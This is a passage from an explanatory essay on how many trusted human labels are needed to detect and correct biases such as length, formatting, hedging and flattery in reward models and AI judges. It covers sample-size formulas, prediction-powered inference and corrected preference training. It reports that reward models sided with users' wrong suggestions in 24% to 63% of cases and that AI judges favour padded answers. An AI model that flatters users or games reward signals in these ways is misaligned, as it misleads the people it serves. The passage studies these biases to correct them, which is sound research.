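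Another approach is to name the qualities that people want and train the reward model to ignore everything else. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels the pair a tie. If only one answer has bullet points, the reward model learns to give no credit for bullet points when the content is irrelevant. The same label covers length, tone and any other difference between the answers, including differences nobody has thought of. It doesn't determine whether those features should count when the answers are relevant, so choosing between the padded and concise answers to the same question would still require a judgement from another source.

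## How many labels: what statistics and experiments show

Developers could find out how far padding sways their raters by having careful reviewers rejudge some of the comparisons. The number of these trusted labels they need depends on the aim. Statisticians can calculate it in advance for measuring a bias or correcting an average. No formula gives a usable number for training a reward model without the bias, so the evidence there comes from experiments.

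### Measuring a bias

Suppose reviewers examine n randomly chosen judgements and mark each as biased or not. If the true share of biased judgements is p, their estimate will fall within a margin m of p about 95% of the time when

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The most labels are needed when p is one half. A margin of 5 percentage points then requires 385 labels, and a margin of 2 points requires about 2,400. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 385 labels are enough for either 80,000 or 80 million comparisons. If only 5% of judgements are biased, 73 labels are enough for the 5-point margin, but the resulting interval, from 0 to 10%, is too wide to be of much use. A 1-point margin would require about 1,800 labels.

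If reviewers draw a separate sample for each of ten biases, they need ten times as many labels as for one, or 3,850 for a 5-point margin. They could instead check the same 385 judgements for all ten biases, which would mean less reading but the same number of labels. With ten separate estimates, there is also a 40% chance that at least one is off by more than 5 points. To be 95% sure that all ten are within the margin, reviewers would need about 790 judgements for each bias.

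All this assumes that a reviewer can recognise the bias in a single judgement, which is often impossible with length. The alternative is to compare how often raters and reviewers pick the longer response. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test in which a language model applying a rule to prefer longer responses matched 57.1% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena. About 390 ordinary choices, without any trusted labels, give an 80% chance of detecting a preference of that size. But some of that preference may be a sound one for detail. Suppose careful reviewers would pick the longer response 54% of the time, leaving a bias of 3.1 percentage points. If reviewers and raters disagree on 30% of comparisons, reviewers would have to judge about 2,440 comparisons in total to have the same chance of detecting the bias.

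Published studies often use far fewer labels. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests whether AI judges (language models that evaluate responses in place of people) like markdown formatting more than readers do. Two volunteers compared 30 pairs of responses and preferred the formatted one in 57% of their 60 verdicts. Even if the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would run from 44% to 69%. Four of the five AI judges preferred the formatted version more often than the volunteers did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The largest gap is convincing even with a sample this small, but the smallest could be chance, and the paper recommends a larger study.

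The same problem affects the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which people judged 100 counterfactual pairs per feature. For vagueness, the 95% interval for the fall in disagreement after extra training runs from 9.4 to 36.0 points. For length, the estimated fall is 3.4 points, and the interval runs from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. Narrowing that interval enough to exclude zero would take roughly 1,600 pairs by the same method. Comparing the two versions of each reward model pair by pair would take fewer, because the differences between pairs would cancel out.

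### Correcting a large sample with a small one

Reviewers don't have to produce the whole estimate themselves if a cheaper, biased source has judged every case. Suppose an AI judge marks 30% of 80,000 choices as biased. Reviewers examine 500 of them at random and mark 22%, while the AI judge marks 31% of the same 500. The AI judge therefore overstates the rate by about 9 points, and the corrected estimate is 21%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this procedure and showed how to attach valid confidence intervals to the result. In general,

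estimate = average prediction over the large set + average of (trusted label − prediction) over the small set

The second term removes the AI judge's average error without requiring anyone to know its cause, which could be length, tone or something nobody has identified.

The reduction in trusted labels needed depends on how much variation the AI judge's predictions leave unexplained. A yes-or-no quantity that is "yes" half the time has a variance of 0.25. If the predictions reduce the unexplained variance to 0.10, then 500 trusted labels give the same precision as 1,250 would without predictions, because 0.10/500 equals 0.25/1,250. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) turn this into a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variance, and there are many more predictions than trusted labels, the number of trusted labels needed falls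 by about that share.

The saving is large only if the judge is accurate. The table applies the rule to a judge with the same error rate in both directions, when the two answers are equally common.

| Judge agrees with trusted labels | Variance explained | Trusted labels that do the work of 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 6% | about 1,170 |
| 78% | 31% | about 860 |
| 89% | 60% | about 500 |
| 95% | 81% | about 240 |

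The saving is smaller still when the bias is rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of biased choices and wrongly marks 10% of sound ones. By the formulas of Chen and colleagues, it saves 43% of the trusted labels when 20% of choices are biased, but only 20% of the labels when 5% of choices are biased. The judge is right almost 90% of the time in both cases, but when the bias is rare, most of the choices it marks as biased are sound.

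A poor judge can make the estimate less precise if its predictions get full weight. A judge whose marks are unrelated to the truth would double the number of trusted labels needed in the balanced case. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to multiply the predictions by an adjustable weight. The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as one from trusted labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasises that this guarantee requires the predictions to be independent of the data used for the correction. A judge trained on the same 500 labels would look more accurate on them than it really is, and the correction would be too small.

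Cheap labels can replace trusted ones at a known rate, but only up to a limit. Chen and colleagues explain that, when estimating an average, this limit applies to every estimator that is unbiased in large samples. With the judge that agrees 89% of the time, about 500 trusted labels would still be needed even if the supply of AI labels were unlimited. Only a judge that predicted the trusted labels perfectly would make them unnecessary, and checking that it did would itself require trusted labels.

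Developers might also save labels by choosing which cases to review. In an invented example, 10% of comparisons look doubtful, and a judge errs on 40% of those and 5% of the rest, or 8.5% overall. Reviewers who looked only at doubtful cases and treated them as typical would estimate the error rate at 40%. If they instead sample both groups and weight each group's error rate by its share of all comparisons, 386 labels divided optimally between the groups give the same precision as 500 random ones. The saving is modest because most comparisons are in the group that looks safe, which reviewers still have to check.

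### Training on corrected feedback

An average is a single number, but a reward model or an assistant has to respond correctly to an open-ended range of cases. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to training, for a developer who has a large set of comparisons labelled by an AI judge and a small set labelled by people.

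Pooling human labels with the AI judge's labels does not remove the bias, as the padded example shows. Suppose the AI judge picks the padded response in 73% of 10,000 comparisons, although people would pick each response half the time. Adding 500 human labels lowers the padded response's share to 72% and the inferred gap in score from 1 to 0.94. If human labels made up a fifth of the data, the gap would still be 0.77. About 89% of the labels would have to come from people to reduce the gap to 0.1 by pooling alone.

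The same 500 human labels are much more useful as a correction. They show that the judge picks the padded response about 23 percentage points too often, and subtracting this from 73% gives 50%, or a gap of zero. Chance error remains, and if the judge and the people disagree on 40% of comparisons, the 95% interval for the gap extends about 0.2 on either side of zero.

Xia and colleagues build this subtraction into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. As in reward modelling, each comparison adds a penalty, or loss, that is larger when the assistant's probabilities fit the label badly. Their version minimises

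average loss on AI labels − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The second average covers the comparisons that both people and the AI judge have labelled. The weight w corrects for differences between the two collections. If a type of response pair is twice as common in the AI-labelled collection as in the human-labelled one, each human-labelled example of it counts double. When the same model wrote all the responses, w is 1.

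The main theorem limits how far the trained assistant can fall short of the best one available. Apart from constants, the limit is

√(v/N) + √(v × d/n) + √d × (error in w)

where N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels, v the complexity of the assistant and d the rate at which the AI judge and people disagree. With plenty of AI labels and accurate weights, the middle term dominates. Halving it takes four times as many human labels. A judge that disagrees with people 10% of the time needs only a quarter as many as one that disagrees 40% of the time. The theorem describes how the requirement changes but doesn't give the requirement itself, because it leaves the constants open and v may be enormous for a large language model.

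It also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the assistant is flexible enough to express the true reward, and that the human-labelled collection covers the kinds of response in the AI-labelled one. If people had labelled only short responses, no weighting could correct the judge's bias towards long ones.

A second method drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and directly estimates how often people would prefer the assistant's responses to the starting model's. Xia and colleagues prove that no standard estimator can be more precise than this one in large samples, provided that the estimates of human preference based on the AI judge become accurate as the data grow. A judge with a fixed bias toward longer responses would not meet that condition, though the correction can still remove its average error.

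### How the correction performed

In most experiments, Xia and colleagues started with labels they treated as correct, flipped 40% of them at random to imitate a poor AI judge, and then restored the correct label for a randomly chosen fifth of the comparisons. They trained one assistant on the mixture, one with the corrected loss, and one on correct labels only. Another experiment replaced the flipped labels with labels from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and treated those from the larger Qwen3-30B as correct. The table gives the share of test cases in which each assistant's output beat a comparison text. Where outputs were tested at two randomness settings, it gives the result for the less random one.

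| Task | Source of errors | Mixed labels | Corrected loss | Correct labels only | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries | random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue | random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue | weaker AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The correction closed most of the gap with a fifth of the trusted labels. But random flips are noise rather than bias. If everybody prefers response A to response B, A still wins 60% of the labels after the flips, so collecting more labels would eventually reveal the right order.

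The experiment with the weaker judge is closer to the real problem, because a model's errors are likely to follow patterns. The judge's labels disagreed with the trusted ones 38% of the time, almost the same rate as in the experiment with random flips, but the correction closed only 60% of the gap. This fits the idea that systematic errors are harder to correct than the same number of random ones, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two dialogue experiments also used different responses and different models to score them.

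The second method improved results less. On summaries, its assistant won 71.7% of comparisons, while the uncorrected version won 66.2% and a version with entirely correct labels won 85.3%. An existing method without the correction won slightly more, 73.1%. Giving extra weight to the trusted labels raised the corrected version's win rate to 77.6%.

The main comparisons do not include an assistant trained on the trusted fifth alone. Without one, we can't tell how much the AI labels contributed, and so how far they replaced trusted labels. Xia and colleagues also report no results for other shares of trusted labels in these experiments. A fifth is a large share. It would amount to 5,000 trusted labels if each of the 25,000 film reviews in the training set supplied one comparison.

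### Experiments with a few hundred examples

Correcting one named bias in a trained reward model can take far fewer examples. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers before it calculates a score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) average these lists over responses with an unwanted property and over matching responses without it. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and they remove the component along it from each new response's list before the model calculates the score. For most datasets, they used 500 examples to find the direction.

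One target was the reward models' bias against hedging. On average, five reward models were 22.6 points less likely to score a correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. After the correction, the average penalty was close to zero. A template added the words of doubt to one version of each answer, so no one labelled the examples individually. The only human judgement in the 500 examples was that hedging alone should not make a correct answer lose to a wrong one.

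The correction also made some scoring worse. Fein and colleagues hold that a plain correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged one. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the strongest models, always scored answers this way on school mathematics questions that it could answer. Afterwards, it did so only 59.9% of the time. The examples had removed the model's penalty for hedging in general, including where that penalty was justified.

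The direction of the length bias varied between models. DeBERTa, an old reward model, preferred a correct mathematical solution to an incorrect one 83.7% of the time when the correct one was verbose, but only 49.5% of the time when it was concise. The correction reduced the 83.7% to 46.6%, which shows that the model's apparent skill came from its preference for length. Newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, tended to penalise verbose solutions. Skywork-Qwen-8B chose the correct solution 84.9% of the time when it was concise and 71.0% when it was verbose, and the correction raised the 71.0% to 81.4%.

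In a test closer to practical use, Fein's group built a length correction from 293 general prompts, then had the reward models rank 64 candidate responses to each of 512 new prompts. The average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The group made new examples for this test instead of reusing those from school mathematics, because the source of the examples affects how well the correction works. Each new subject may therefore need its own labelled examples.

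The correction did not work for flattery. The five models sided with a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions that they answered correctly without the suggestion. Fein's group found no setting of the correction that reduced this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing some other loss. More labels of the same kind would locate the direction more precisely, but they would not separate the two kinds of agreement, because the direction contains both.

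A single bit can be enough when a model already represents the behaviour separately. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds a reward from weighted scores for named behaviours. An AI model labelled the data under instructions to follow a written constitution that discouraged sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive. Requiring every undesirable behaviour to have a weight of zero or less made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions. This constraint takes one yes-or-no decision per behaviour. The rest of the information is in the instrument that scores each response for sycophancy, which somebody has to build first.

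### Does the number matter?

Most of these experiments tested only one number of labels, so they cannot show whether half as many would have worked as well. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. They trained separately on 1,000 counterfactual pairs for length, 1,000 for vagueness, and 750 for jargon with 250 ordinary examples added. They also trained on all three biases together, with 500 pairs for each. The combined run reduced disagreement with people by 3.6 points for length (3.4 in the separate run), 15.1 for jargon (17.1 separately) and 17.9 for vagueness (22.8 separately).

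Training with half to two-thirds as many pairs for each bias thus kept most of the gains. The combined run also included 1,000 pairs about the other two biases, which may have helped, since jargon and vagueness often come with length. The intervals are also so wide that a large difference can't be ruled out. The result suggests that returns diminish at some point below 1,000 pairs, but it doesn't identify that point.

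More labels clearly helped the simulated robot arm of Schwarzer and colleagues and the language models that Fettach and De Bie tested. The robot arm's labels were tasks with known goals, and the language models' labels were annotated news articles. Neither set consisted of corrections to a reward model.

A few labels can also create a bias, as the 2% of false labels did in the experiments of Li and colleagues. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports a similar effect without training the judge. An AI judge was given a few labelled examples in its instructions and then decided whether to accept answers. When the examples were skewed towards acceptance, the judge accepted about 82% of answers on each of two datasets, 27 and 16 points more than with the comparison sets. An equal skew towards rejection had no such effect. With one set in which only a quarter of the examples were acceptances,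 the judge's acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of the human rate. The balance of a small set of labels therefore matters as well as its size.

At the other extreme, a large number of labels may do nothing to solve the problem. The 52,326 error-free comparisons of Tien and colleagues also failed to produce a good reward for a task in which a simulated arm must reach a target. The arm trained on the learned reward succeeded in 10% of attempts, against 83% with the true reward. In further tests on this task, performance improved greatly when they removed inputs irrelevant to the goal, such as joint angles. Removing these inputs supplied information about which features don't matter, which the comparisons had not provided.

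The table compares the main results. The last column shows whether the researchers checked for effects on biases that their labels did not cover.

| Task | Kind of label | Number | Effect | Biases without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop reward models penalising hedging (Fein and colleagues) | Contrasting examples from a template | 500 for most datasets | Penalty fell from 22.6 points to about 0 | Main results give general accuracy only |
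| Reduce disagreement over vagueness (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Counterfactual pairs | 1,000 | Fell by 22.7 points | Not tested |
| The same, with length and jargon (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Counterfactual pairs | 500 per bias | Fell by 17.9 points | Not tested |
| Train assistants on poor labels (Xia and colleagues) | Trusted labels | A fifth of the data | Closed 60–92% of the gap | Covered only by overall win rates |
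| Calibrate a model that marks biased choices (Horter and colleagues) | Annotated examples | 20 per bias, 580 in all | Ranked the biased answer correctly in 82% of pairs | At most 1 point of gain on four kinds it could not recognise |
| Find bias triggers in news (Fettach and De Bie) | Annotated articles | 10, with about 80 triggers | Scores rose from 0.45–0.62 to 0.64–0.69 | Not tested |

### What the numbers take for granted

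Every figure above counts labels that somebody has decided to trust. The formulas work equally well whichever source is trusted, as two experiments by Xia and colleagues illustrate. In one, Qwen3-30B stood in for human annotators, and a smaller model's labels needed correcting. In the other, Qwen3-30B was the low-quality judge, and its labels were corrected towards those of gpt-oss-20b.

Xia and colleagues correct an AI judge towards human choices, so any human taste for padding becomes part of the target. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) points out that a difference between an AI judge and people may count in the judge's favour if it comes from a human bias, yet recommends correcting towards people when agreement with them is the goal. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats human labels as a noisy target for this reason. A developer who wants to remove human bias could use the same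 equations with hurried raters in place of the AI judge and careful reviewers in place of the people. But the regress of labels remains. If the reviewers share 5 points of the raters' bias, 2,400 labels will give an interval of 2 points either way around a value that is wrong by 5.

Trusted labels can be unreliable for individual pairs even when the labellers share no bias. Bharadwaj's group had three people judge each pair and scored their agreement as 1 for a unanimous verdict and two-thirds for a split one. Agreement averaged 86% for vagueness, but only 72% for length and 74% for flattery, which is about what three people would average by choosing between two responses at random (75%, or slightly less if they sometimes called a tie). The majority still preferred the shorter response in about two-thirds of the length pairs, so the labels contain information about what people generally like.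 They are much weaker evidence about which response in a particular pair is better, which is what reward models are trained or tested on.

Most of the figures also assume that the biases are already known. Five hundred examples of hedging correct only for hedging, and each other bias needs its own examples once someone has thought of it. Trusted labels that record only which response is better are an exception, because they correct for whatever made the ordinary labels differ from them. Their usefulness is limited by how often a bias occurs. A random sample of 300 comparisons has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a bias that affects 1% of comparisons, but it will contain only about three. To estimate how often raters choose wrongly in such cases, to within 5 percentage points, reviewers would need 385 of them. If the reviewers don't know what to look for, they would have to judge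 about 38,500 comparisons to find that many.
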